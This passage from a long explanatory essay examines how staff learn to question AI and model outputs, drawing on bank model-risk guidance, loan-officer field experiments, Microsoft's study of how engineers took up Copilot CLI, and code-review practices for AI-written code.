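Juniors often learn new software first, so it is natural for seniors to learn from them. Beane and Anthony studied this in urological surgery and investment banking, and most of the arrangements they saw went badly. Besides the bankers who learned in secret, some surgeons delayed the new technology, and others learned just enough about it to criticise it. These seniors ended up with shallow knowledge, and their juniors suffered too.

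A few seniors in both professions, however, openly arranged to explore the technology with their juniors. They came to understand it well, and gave the juniors templates and annotated guides that drew on their own experience. Unlike other seniors, they believed that technical expertise would raise their standing among their peers. A bank that wants partners to learn this way may therefore get further by giving them credit for it than by offering another training course.

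Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues are more doubtful about juniors teaching generative AI. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* describes their interviews in July and August 2023 with 78 junior consultants who had used GPT-4 on a business problem. The researchers asked whether using AI might create challenges in working with managers, and how to deal with any such challenges. They then compared the answers with what AI experts would recommend.

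The juniors mostly suggested changing what people do, such as training users to validate the AI's results. MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling* (2024) reports that they also proposed having managers review their prompts and the AI's responses. The experts preferred to change the system, for example by using models that link to their sources, or to restrict AI to tasks where some errors are acceptable.

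The experts have a good point about cost. In the earlier payments team example, a check that took $60 of an engineer's time was worth making only if more than 1.2% of outputs were wrong. If links to sources cut the cost to $15, that threshold would fall to 0.3%. Training people to validate results might make them quicker at it, but it wouldn't otherwise reduce the cost.

But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the juniors. They had one or two years of experience and little practice with the technology. The researchers also asked them about working with their managers, which tends to produce answers about routines within a project, and a junior consultant can't redesign the firm's software. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, and many of today's juniors have used AI for years. The suggestion that managers should look at prompts and responses also resembles what the co-constructing bankers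 did, since it lets a senior see the junior's choices as well as the result.

Lifshitz-Assaf's sharper criticism is of leaders, who she says are "over-trusting the juniors and their ability to know what's right". A partner makes the same mistake when she assumes that her analyst must understand the software because he runs it. Seniors still have reason to listen to juniors. An analyst who has seen two packages give valuations of the same company that differ by billions of dollars can teach a partner something important without being an expert on either package. But he is a much less reliable guide to which errors the firm can tolerate, and the partner is responsible for that decision anyway.

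## Bank rules and trials that make staff question a model

In the investment bank's partitioned teams, nobody was responsible for examining the software's assumptions. American bank supervisors had already tried to close this kind of gap in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to assign people to question their models, and described what those people would need in order to do it well.

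### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The supervisors defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into an estimate. This included credit scores, as well as methods that took experts' opinions as inputs but produced a number.

Regulators expected banks to validate their models, which means testing whether a model works as intended and finding where it fails. Validators were generally supposed to be people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. Their job was to examine the reasoning behind the design, compare the model's predictions with later outcomes, and make sure someone kept monitoring the model after launch.

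The supervisors based this on a principle they called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. It depends on competence, incentives and influence. A validator without the technical skill won't find the flaw. One whose bonus depends on the launch has a reason to keep quiet about it. If the business can ignore the validator, the bank can use the model even after the validator reports the flaw. The two-checker experiments were mostly about how hard people look for errors, but the supervisors also cared whether anyone has to act on what they find.

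Validators can also see errors that no single loan officer could. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, and the true rate is 2.5%. An officer who handles 300 loans a year expects 6 defaults and gets 7.5 on average, but luck alone often moves the number by two or three. A validator with the records of all 20,000 loans expects 400 defaults and sees about 500, and luck usually moves that number by only 20 or so. A recession could also explain the gap, so the validator still has to check the cause. If each default costs $20,000, the extra 100 cost the bank $2 million a year, while a $200,000 validation costs $10 per loan.

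### The guidance in force in late 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new joint guidance, published in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, rescinded the OCC's own copy of SR 11-7 and its handbook on model risk management.

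In the revised guidance, the agencies still call for effective challenge by critics with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. But they now apply the word "model" only to complex methods, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and they expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also write that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. That is sensible, although a separate reporting line was one of the few signs of independence that an outsider could easily verify.

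The largest change is that the agencies promise not to issue supervisory criticism merely for ignoring the guidance. They can still act if poor management of model risk results in unsafe practices or violations of law. So a validator who meets resistance can no longer say that examiners will object if the bank skips a step, only that they may object if the result is unsafe or illegal. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

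The April guidance covers conventional AI but leaves out generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave the choice of controls to each bank's risk management. The guidance therefore covers an ordinary machine-learning model that a large bank uses to score applicants, but not a chatbot that reads a company's accounts and drafts the credit assessment, even though the chatbot's mistakes may be harder to predict. The agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

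PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that AI had started to come up in routine bank examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

In November the OCC (2026) gave its own examiners a framework that mainly covers generative and agentic AI and lists credit decisions among the uses they might review. (Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call AI.) The OCC suggests grading each use by how much harm a failure could cause and how freely the system can act, so a crude program that can move money may deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory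 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists human review before anyone uses an output as one possible control. But the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). No federal guidance on model risk now calls for a bank to have an independent person challenge a generative credit tool.

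### One credit model, from developer to loan officer

An invented example shows what the process can achieve for a conventional model. A developer builds a model that estimates a small business's chance of defaulting within a year. She writes down its purpose, trains it on the bank's past loans, and tests it on later loans that she held back. It predicts well which of the later loans defaulted.

The validator notices that every business in the data had received a loan. The bank never learned whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so the good test results are little evidence of how well the model works for businesses like them. This is a serious weakness if the bank plans to use the model to lend to new kinds of customer, and the developer could easily have missed it because her tests used the same data. The validator might ask her to compare the model with another lender's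 results, or might let the bank use it only for the kinds of business it already lends to.

The bank approves the model with that restriction, and it then gives a loan officer a 6% chance of default for a bakery and a recommendation to decline the loan. The officer knows that the bakery has just signed a contract to supply a hospital. Whether he can use that knowledge sensibly depends on what he knows about the model. He has a good reason to depart from the recommendation if someone has told him that the model uses last year's accounts and can't factor in new contracts. Without that information, he has to guess whether the 6% already reflects the contract.

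The process has a weak point because the validator learns a great deal about where the model fails, but the loan officer makes the decision. The agencies write that users benefit from understanding a model's limitations, and that a sound model can still be risky if people misuse it. A bank can satisfy both statements by describing the limitations in a validation report that no loan officer reads.

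### Where validation turns into paperwork

The validator could also have rerun the developer's tests on the same data, obtained the same numbers, written something under every heading and signed the report. The file would look much like one from a serious validation. In the terms of the two-checker experiments, the validator and the developer would miss almost all the same errors, so the second check would add very little.

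In January 2012, soon after the supervisors issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way to estimate the possible losses of a trading unit, which went on to lose about $6 billion that year. The bank's own inquiry concluded that the unit had pressed for quick approval, and that this pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. One spreadsheet divided by a sum instead of the average its designer had intended, which made the risk look smaller. The reviewers had a separate role and a formal duty to object, but they seem to have lacked the time, and perhaps the influence, to do so. The agencies' current guidance leaves room for similar pressure, since it allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete if it takes precautions such as limiting the model's use.

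In 2025, the OCC corrected misreadings of its guidance and confirmed that community banks need not validate their models every year, according to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. Yearly validation could have become the standard because an examiner can check a date in a minute, whereas judging whether a validator asked good questions takes expertise and most of a day. Some banks may have been validating yearly for the wrong reason, though the validations may still have been useful.

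An examiner could check whether validators are really questioning models by asking what changed as a result of each validation. If validators have reviewed 80 models and have never restricted, altered or rejected one, they may only be filling in forms. But the developers may also have become careful because they knew a tough reviewer was coming, in which case the rule is working very well. To find out which is true, the bank could give its validators a model with a planted flaw, much as psychologists tested the plant operators and circuit-board inspectors.

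### Loan officers who could see an algorithm's reasons

Validation happens mostly before a loan officer sees a recommendation. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied what happens afterwards, in a field experiment where human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Across four conditions, evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either made alone, though the size of the benefit varied across conditions.

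In the interview in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says the researchers varied what evaluators could see, and does not mention any instruction to be sceptical. Seeing the algorithm's main reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but made them better at choosing when to disagree. The article's introduction instead presents the research as evidence that loan officers do better when someone encourages them to evaluate AI critically.

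Evaluators benefited most from noticing when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself. For example, it might rate a shopkeeper as a high risk while listing ten years of punctual repayment among the factors it highlights. Evaluators were more likely to overrule recommendations like that, and more likely to be right when they did. Evaluators who only judged an applicant differently from the algorithm also disagreed with its recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better. The researchers chose who saw the rationale, but they probably didn't choose which cases looked contradictory, so the evidence that noticing contradictions helped is weaker than the evidence that the rationale helped.

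Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse, and an example shows why. Suppose an algorithm is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants. One evaluator overrules it 40 times, correcting 30 errors and introducing 10, so her decisions are right 920 times. A second evaluator overrules it 200 times, correcting 80 errors but introducing 120, so his decisions are right only 860 times. A manager who counted only the errors each evaluator corrected would wrongly rate the second one higher.

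Lu reports that the gains in fairness came from fewer wrongful rejections of good borrowers, without a significant increase in the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. This helps applicants, but whether the lender gains depends on how much it loses on a default compared with what it earns on a good loan. If a default loses $10,000 and a good loan earns $1,000, one extra default cancels the profit from ten good loans, so an officer who reverses a rejection has to be right about 91% of the time to break even. An increase in defaults too small to be statistically significant could therefore still matter to the lender.

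In a closely related field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (2025, *1 + 1 > 2?*) found that evaluators who had both plentiful information and the machine's explanations predicted more accurately and showed less gender bias. The two papers share two researchers and have very similar designs, so they are not fully independent confirmation of each other.

### When loan officers improve on the AI's offer

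An explanation helps a loan officer spot a bad recommendation, but the officer can also know something that the AI doesn't. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied this using records from a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. The lender relied on human experts until 2020, then let an AI decide alone. In mid-2023 it brought loan officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults.

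The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and must record the reasons. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit under the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit under the AI's terms. On average the officers added value, mostly by changing the amount of the loan. But the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the money lent.

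Chen and colleagues then looked for circumstances in which officers did better or worse. The last column of this table converts their results into yuan for a 500,000-yuan loan (roughly $70,000).

| Circumstance | How the researchers detected it | Associated change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Officer used "soft" information | Notes on business prospects, family support or personal referrals | 1,000 to 2,300 yuan more |
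| Officer had conflicting incentives | Shared hometown with the borrower, remote customer staff, fewer approvals than colleagues | 2,900 to 4,900 yuan less |
| Officer distrusted the AI or was tired | Complex cases, requests for data the AI had already used, peak hours, days near holidays | 1,100 to 7,100 yuan less |

Officers who had approved fewer loans than their colleagues added less value. An officer who sees that she is behind presumably becomes more willing to approve a loan, or a larger one. The experiments on trust did not include this kind of peer influence, which can occur without anyone mentioning the AI.

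The measure of distrust is harder to interpret. When an officer asks a borrower for hard data that the AI has already processed, the researchers treat it as a sign of aversion to the algorithm, but an officer checking the AI's work would ask for the same data. The lower profits may mean that rechecking figures is a poor use of a half-hour meeting, and that officers should use the time to learn things the AI can't find out. Or officers may ask for the figures when something about the application already looks wrong, in which case the question was reasonable and the borrower explains the lower profits.

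On 1 July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly by the quality of their loans, including defaults, as well as by the number they approved. Afterwards, soft information added more value and conflicting incentives did less damage, but distrust and fatigue did more damage. Perhaps officers who feared blame for defaults trusted their own judgement too much. However, this is a before-and-after comparison at one company, and other things may have changed that summer.

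The sample also leaves out loans that officers refused, so it misses what may be their most valuable and most harmful decisions, which are rejecting bad loans that the AI recommended and rejecting good ones. Some experimental evidence does support giving people discretion. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in which suppliers who sold goods on credit received recommendations from an automated system. Credit risk fell further, on average, for the half who had more freedom to depart from the recommendations.

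### A trial of helpful colleagues

None of these lending studies tests whether one loan officer can teach another to use AI well, but a trial that began in September 2026 may come close. Castro (2026) and five other researchers registered it in July under the title *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*. A commercial bank with 80 branches is introducing a generative AI tool, customised with the bank's policies, procedures and product information, to help loan officers assess credit applications.

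In the first phase, 40 branches receive the tool and standard training. The researchers grouped them into 20 pairs of similar branches and randomly chose one branch in each pair to have a facilitator, an employee picked for being helpful and good with technology. The facilitator encourages colleagues to use the tool, solves problems and passes on what others have learned. The trial measures how much officers use the tool and how good their credit decisions are. It runs until the end of December 2027 and has no results yet.

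Random assignment keeps homophily and shared managers from biasing the results. Measuring both use and decisions is also much better than counting logins. If facilitators raise use but decisions don't improve, the bank will only have made staff more enthusiastic about the tool. Decisions could also improve while use stays the same, which may mean colleagues have learned when to disregard the tool.

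Twenty pairs is a fairly small sample. The simplest test counts the pairs in which the facilitator's branch did better, and the researchers would need at least 15 of 20 to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. If each pair had a 70% chance of favoring the facilitator's branch, the trial would have only about a 42% chance of reaching 15. A test that also uses the size of each difference should improve those odds, and the researchers hope to add the other 40 branches later. The public registration also doesn't define decision quality. If it is measured by defaults, many loans made in late 2027 will be too recent to have gone bad.

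The facilitator's job is to encourage use, and it may or may not include teaching people to question the output. An enthusiast might show colleagues how to get a credit assessment in two minutes, which sets a descriptive norm of accepting the output, or might tell them that the tool overlooks seasonal income in farm businesses, which helps them check it. The trial will measure the combined effect of whatever the facilitators do.

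### What a rule, a prompt and a colleague can each change

A rule can determine who must review a model before anyone relies on it and whose objection counts. It can also give a validator the power to stop a launch, which a colleague can't do. But there is surprisingly little evidence that banks' validation rules prevent losses, given how long banks have had them. Researchers could compare banks just above and just below the new $30 billion threshold, before and after April 2026, to see whether validators forced fewer changes at the smaller banks and whether those banks' models then predicted worse. Few banks are close to that size, and many may keep their old habits, so only a large effect would show up.

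A prompt is much easier to add, but a general one probably does little. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not significantly reduce errors. The loan evaluators improved when they saw the algorithm's reasons, which gave them something specific to examine. No one in the loan experiment received only a reminder to be critical, so it doesn't show whether adding one to a bank's screen would help. It also doesn't show whether evaluators who had learned to spot contradictions would still judge well without the reasons.

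A colleague can explain things that are too local or too recent for a rule to cover, such as which figures the tool got wrong last week. At the Zhejiang lender, officers write down their reasons for every decision, so a newcomer could in principle learn from a hundred cases in which a senior officer departed from the AI. Chen and colleagues used those notes to measure soft information and did not examine whether anyone else reads them.

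A good rule may also weaken checking elsewhere. An officer who hears that experts have validated the model has a reason to look less closely, just as people found fewer defects in circuit boards that a robot had apparently already inspected. This is partly justified because the experts know the model better than he does, but they tested it on thousands of past loans and don't know about the bakery's new contract. A bank could test for this effect by telling a random half of its officers that the model had passed validation, telling the rest where the validators had found it weak, and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

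## How a new AI coding tool spread among Microsoft engineers

Microsoft researchers Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, used company records on tens of thousands of engineers to see who started using Copilot CLI, a new AI tool, between January and April 2026. The workforce was much larger than that of the bank that tested facilitators, but the researchers did not assign anything at random.

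Copilot CLI is a coding agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. An engineer types a request into the command line, a text window for running programs, and the agent carries it out. Microsoft's engineers had used other versions of Copilot inside their code editors for several years, so the study is about people adding another AI tool, not adopting their first.

### Who could adopt, and what counted as exposure

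The researchers started with every Microsoft employee who had a software engineer's job title. They left out anyone who had ever had access to Claude Code, a rival agent from Anthropic, because those engineers faced a different choice. This excluded two whole divisions. They also left out anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January. The remaining engineers could all start using the tool but had not yet done so. Earlier researchers looked for traces of AI in public code, so they could not distinguish developers who avoided AI from those who used it without leaving a trace.

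The study ends on 29 April, shortly before Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose Claude Code and should move to Copilot CLI. In the study's records, that move would have looked like a wave of voluntary adoption.

For each engineer and each week, the researchers calculated the share of her code-review partners who had used Copilot CLI in the previous 14 days. A partner was anyone with whom she had exchanged at least three reviews in the 13 weeks before January. The researchers also calculated the share of users among everyone who reported to the same manager's manager, and noted whether her own manager had used the tool in those 14 days.

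These records show who used the tool, but not what the engineer saw. A colleague who ran the tool alone counts as exposure, and so does one who tried it once and complained about it. The engineer counts as a user from the first time she opens the tool, even if she discards everything it writes, so first use does not show that she relies on it.

The weekly model has this form:

log odds of first use = week + division + engineer's background + colleagues' recent use

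The week term controls for anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday or the tool's general release on 25 February, and the division term controls for lasting differences between large parts of the company. The engineer's background covers rank, years at Microsoft, earlier coding activity and earlier use of Copilot in an editor. Engineers leave the data once they have tried the tool. The model therefore tests whether, among similar engineers in the same division and week who haven't yet tried it, those with more colleagues using it are more likely to start.

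### How strongly colleagues' use predicted first use

Engineers with recent users around them were much more likely to start using the tool. The table compares them with engineers who had no recent users around them. For illustration, the third column is calculated as if each engineer in this comparison group had a 2% chance of trying the tool in a given week.

| Who had used the tool in the previous 14 days | Odds of first use | Weekly chance, assuming a 2% baseline |
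|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of code-review partners | 54% higher | 3.0% |
| The direct manager | 82% higher | 3.6% |
| More than a quarter of engineers under the same manager's manager | 216% higher | 6.1% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 2% chance means odds of 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. Odds that are 216% higher are 3.16 times as large, or 0.0645, which is a chance of 0.0645 / 1.0645 = 6.1%.

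If the weekly chance of trying the tool stayed constant, 63% of engineers with a 6.1% chance would try it within 16 weeks, compared with 28% of those with a 2% chance. An engineer exposed in all three ways would have a weekly chance of about 15%, because the model multiplies the odds.

These results don't establish that the wider group matters more than close colleagues, because the same share can mean very different numbers of people. If an engineer has four review partners and 40 people work under her manager's manager, a quarter is one person in the first group and ten in the second. Close colleagues also often belong to both groups, so the model has to estimate separate effects for overlapping sets of people. Henley (2026), in *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI*, writes that managers had an even bigger effect than review partners. That compares one person's use with use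 by a quarter of a group, so it doesn't show whose example matters more either.

### Who kept using it, and how little rank mattered

An engineer counted as staying with Copilot CLI if she used it on at least five of the 14 days starting with her first use. The odds of staying were 66% higher when over a quarter of the wider group used it and 22% higher when her manager did. Use by review partners was about as strongly associated with staying as with trying the tool.

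These percentages are smaller than the ones for first use, but their effect also depends on the starting rate. If 40% of new users normally stay, odds 66% higher would raise that to about 53%, and odds 22% higher would raise it to 45%. The increase to 53% would be substantial, though still smaller than the gap between 28% and 63% in the first-use example.

Engineers with many users around them were more likely to keep using the tool, even though people who try a tool because everyone around them has it are presumably less keen than those who seek it out alone. Their colleagues may have helped them over early difficulties, the tool may have suited the group's work, or the pressure that made them start may have continued.

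Engineers who had used Copilot in an editor on more than 60 days had 83% higher odds of trying the new command-line version than those who had never used Copilot. But at every level of earlier use, engineers had 12% to 15% lower odds of staying with the new version than those new to Copilot. The researchers suggest this is because earlier users had a familiar tool to go back to. Selection may also play a part, because an engineer who had avoided Copilot for months and then tried the command-line version probably had a particular reason to want it.

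Rank made little difference to whether engineers started using the tool. The two most junior grades had 13% and 14% lower odds of first use than mid-level engineers, and the grade just above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. With a 2% baseline, the weekly chance of first use would range from 1.7% to 2.4% across these grades. Managers did not differ detectably from mid-level engineers. People in their first year at Microsoft had 11% higher odds than those who had been there for five to 15 years.

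These results relate an engineer's adoption of the tool to her own rank, so they don't show whether juniors copy seniors. The researchers could test that with their existing data by splitting each engineer's review partners into those above her and those at her level. The only evidence so far is the result for direct managers, who can also tell engineers to use the tool.

### Influence, resemblance or instructions

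Murphy-Hill and colleagues say in their abstract that first use of the tool "spread primarily through social networks". Later in the paper, they acknowledge that they cannot separate peer influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with each other, and that managers' use may reflect explicit or implicit directives.

The controls account for some of the similarity between colleagues. For instance, if AI enthusiasts tend to work together, their earlier use of Copilot partly captures that. But the records don't show who likes working in the command line or whose project involves the tedious changes that agents do well. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a study of software teams, raises another possibility, that teams that communicate well both adopt AI more readily and interact more.

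The most serious problem is that engineers who work together often share a boss. The division term covers only broad parts of the company, so it can't account for what one manager's manager does for a group of 40. Suppose colleagues have no influence on each other, but one such boss urges her engineers to try the tool, which gives each a 6% weekly chance of starting, while engineers in another group have a 2% chance. After five weeks, about 27% of the first group will have tried it, compared with 10% of the second. From then on, the engineers with more users around them will keep starting at three times the rate of the others, much as the study found.

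The headline of LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) goes too far, because the study did not measure mandates. The article also quotes the psychologist Cat Hicks, who points out that short-term adoption figures look the same whether a team is excited by a tool or afraid of looking foolish without it. Microsoft was encouraging AI use at the time. Semafor's *Behind Microsoft’s efforts to push AI adoption* describes a three-week AI boot camp that the company began expanding in January, starting with human resources staff, and planned to extend to everyone.

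Colleagues probably still have some influence on each other, since there are too many tools for anyone to test them all. Henley describes a 2011 study by Murphy-Hill and Gail Murphy in which developers considered watching peers one of the best ways to discover tools. But neither that study nor the new one shows how much of the 216% would remain after accounting for shared bosses, work and tastes.

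If the influence is strong, wide use of a tool is poor evidence that it suits a team. Henley explains this kind of spread with the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, in which each person adopts something once enough others have. If r is the share who have adopted so far and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower, the share in the next round is

r(next) = F(r)

In a hypothetical team of ten engineers, one would try the tool unprompted, another after seeing one user, another after seeing two, and so on up to nine. All ten would eventually adopt it. But if the engineer who needed to see one user needed to see two instead, the spread would stop after the first person. Two nearly identical teams can therefore end up with 100% and 10% adoption. Unlike an information cascade, this process doesn't require anyone to infer anything about the tool's quality.

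The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and so has an interest in the results. They disclose that this may have shaped their questions and interpretation, though they report no explicit pressure. Their advice to make colleagues' use of AI tools visible would help sell those tools. They also used GitHub Copilot, mostly running Anthropic's Claude models, to draft the paper and to write the code behind every quantitative result in its two studies, and say they verified the code. The associations may still hold, but they would be more convincing if an outside team with access to the records reproduced them.

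### An experiment that would settle it

Microsoft could separate these explanations by choosing the early users at random. It would take 40 groups of engineers, each under one manager's manager, and leave the tool available to everyone. In a random half of the groups, it would pick engineers at random and give them training and time to use the tool. It would pick enough of them, perhaps 40%, to push the share of engineers who had recently used the tool above a quarter. In the other half, it would pick a similar set of engineers but give them no extra training or time. It would then follow only the engineers it had not picked in both halves.

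If colleagues' use causes an engineer's weekly chance of trying the tool to triple, about 63% of the unpicked engineers in the first half should try it within 16 weeks, compared with 28% in the second. If the association exists only because colleagues are similar and share bosses, the two figures should be about the same. With 30 unpicked engineers in each group, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment would reliably detect a difference of about 15 percentage points, less than half the 35-point gap expected in the first case.

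The influence of managers needs a separate test, because they usually set an example and give instructions at the same time. One third of managers could carry on as usual, one third could use the tool openly without asking anyone to follow, and one third could use it openly and tell their teams to try it. Comparing the last two groups would show how much of the 82% depends on being told.

An easier but weaker method would use company reorganisations. When an engineer's manager's manager changes for reasons unrelated to AI, researchers could check whether her chance of starting to use the tool changes to match her new group's use. This would not separate her new colleagues' influence from her new boss's, and neither would assigning new staff to teams at random.

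### More merged code, with no measure of checking

The study's second half measures output by merged pull requests, for Copilot CLI and Claude Code together. The researchers estimated how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without the tools, based on the records of engineers who never used either one. The adopters merged 24% more than this estimate, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain did not clearly fade over four months.

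The researchers also compared each engineer's output across different weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more when they used them on five or more days. They may have used the tools more in weeks when they had many easy changes to make, and the researchers treat the result only as an association.

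A merged pull request doesn't show whether anyone ran the code, read it closely or found a mistake. Careless approval would increase the number of merges, just as writing code faster would. If a team merges 24% more changes and spends the same total time reviewing them, the average review becomes 19% shorter. That may be harmless if the changes are also smaller, but the code-review specialist Michaela Greiler told LeadDev that she worries about "code review surrender", in which engineers approve AI-written changes after a cursory look.

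The paper discusses checking the tools' output mainly through comments from a survey of people who had attended an internal event about AI agents. One of the 609 respondents thought the tools suited experienced developers, who can split up the work and then review the results. Another worried about how junior colleagues would learn to recognise poor output. These comments don't show whether engineers whose colleagues use the tool check its output more or less than others do. The finding that use clusters among colleagues is compatible with either, and also with whole teams using the tool without trusting it.

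### Surveys about colleagues and managers

Microsoft researchers also surveyed people about their colleagues' influence and described the survey in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. According to PEX Network's *Why leadership matters for AI adoption but trusted colleagues may matter more*, 88% of people in the top quarter of AI use called their local peers highly influential, compared with 50% in the bottom quarter.

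The gap is large, but it would look smaller if the comparison included the middle half of users. Heavy use could also lead people to report more influence, because people who use AI a lot have more reason to talk to colleagues about it and then remember those colleagues as influential. A person who avoids AI because nobody nearby uses it has also followed her peers, but may not think of that as influence. The engineers' records don't depend on memory, since they show who used the tool and when, but they share the problem that similar people work together.

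*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) estimates the influence of management using Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees. People who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. The estimate adjusts for demographics but compares different people, so frequent users may simply be more likely to notice a strategy. People who saw a clear strategy were also more likely to get regular feedback from their managers, so Makridis suggests that employees infer the strategy from how managers behave. Frequent use was about twice as common among senior leaders as among staff without managerial roles. Rank mattered much less among Microsoft's engineers, who all did similar work and had the same access.

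Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim about managers' example. It says that when managers actively modelled AI use, employees reported a 30-point lift in trust in agentic AI, a 22-point lift in critical thinking about their AI use and a 17-point lift in the value they got from it. The figures come from a separate online panel survey of 1,800 people, which Microsoft ran in June and July 2025. An earlier Microsoft blog post, *Research Drop* (Benzing, 2025), explains that the survey compared people who agreed that their leaders were role models for effective AI use with people who did not. "Lift" is misleading because it implies that managers' example caused the differences, but nobody changed how managers behaved to test this.

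The sample makes this worse, because 819 of the 1,800 people were directors, vice-presidents or top executives, and only 461 were staff without managerial roles. Suppose 80% of the leaders and 50% of the staff trust AI, and 80% of the leaders but only 40% of the staff see their own bosses as role models. Across these two groups, trust would be about 12 percentage points higher among people with role models, even if the role models had no effect. The real proportions may differ, but Microsoft would need to compare people of the same rank to rule this out.

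The 22-point difference in critical thinking is the most relevant to checking. It would be good news if managers' example raised both trust and scrutiny, but people rated their own thinking, and those who think well of their bosses may also think well of themselves. Benzing (2026) reports in *Research Drop* that 60% of employees in the same survey said they skip accuracy checks when using AI, though some of those checks may not have been worth making. It would be more informative to know whether people with role models skip fewer checks.

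The Work Trend Index includes its own survey of 20,000 AI users, which covered standards as well as use. Among the 16% whom Microsoft classes as the most advanced users, 83% said their manager sets quality standards for AI work, compared with 57% of the rest. The gap was slightly smaller for having a manager who openly uses AI, at 85% compared with 64%. Part of the difference in standards comes from how Microsoft defined advanced users, since the definition depends partly on whether they take part in structured, repeatable AI practices, which are more likely to exist where a manager sets standards.

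Benzing suggests that a leader who openly describes how she caught an AI's mistake probably does more to encourage critical use than any policy or training. The survey didn't test this, but it is plausible, since staff would see that she checks the AI's work as well as uses it. Microsoft could test it by having a random half of its managers describe a mistake they caught, and the other half something useful the tool did, at each weekly meeting. It could then plant errors in the tool's output and compare how many each group's teams catch.

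## How software teams set rules for checking AI-written code

Microsoft's records show which code its engineers merged, but not how carefully a colleague read it first. In most software teams, that reading happens during code review. An author opens a pull request, a colleague reads and comments on the change, and the author revises it until the colleague approves. Some teams now have special rules for code review because AI tools can produce changes faster than people can read them.

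### What a review teaches

In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), Osmani, a programmer who helps build an AI coding tool, describes a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers asked developers why they reviewed code. The most common answer was to find defects, but only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about defects. In the rest, reviewers taught, shared context, suggested better approaches or upheld the team's norms.

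Suppose a new engineer submits 300 lines of payment code that an AI tool wrote. If the reviewer asks what happens when a customer's card expires, and waits for her answer before approving the code, she learns to check such cases before she submits her next change. If he instead approves it after two minutes without a comment, she learns that the team accepts AI-written code without close review. If nobody objects to his quick approval, he learns that the team accepts that too.

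When a reviewer asks a question about code, colleagues can read the exchange later. If the hypothesis about visible checks is right, this makes code review a good place for checking to spread. But a careful review that finds no problems leaves the same record as a careless one, an approval without comments.

Reviewers may teach less when they think an AI wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, recruiting them through emails to developers on public projects and posts on LinkedIn. Of the 195 who gave a usable answer about how AI had changed their communication, 54 described a more direct tone with less mentoring. One had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unmodified AI output, but still helped newcomers who first showed that they understood the change. That is a sensible use of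 limited time, though newcomers who rely heavily on AI may get the least teaching.

*Engagement in Code Review* (2025) describes peer review as a social role from which engineers draw professional identity, but reports that feedback from a language model is less emotionally and socially demanding. A nervous newcomer might reasonably prefer the model's feedback, and would then hear less from colleagues about what they expect.

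### Why the work moves to reviewers

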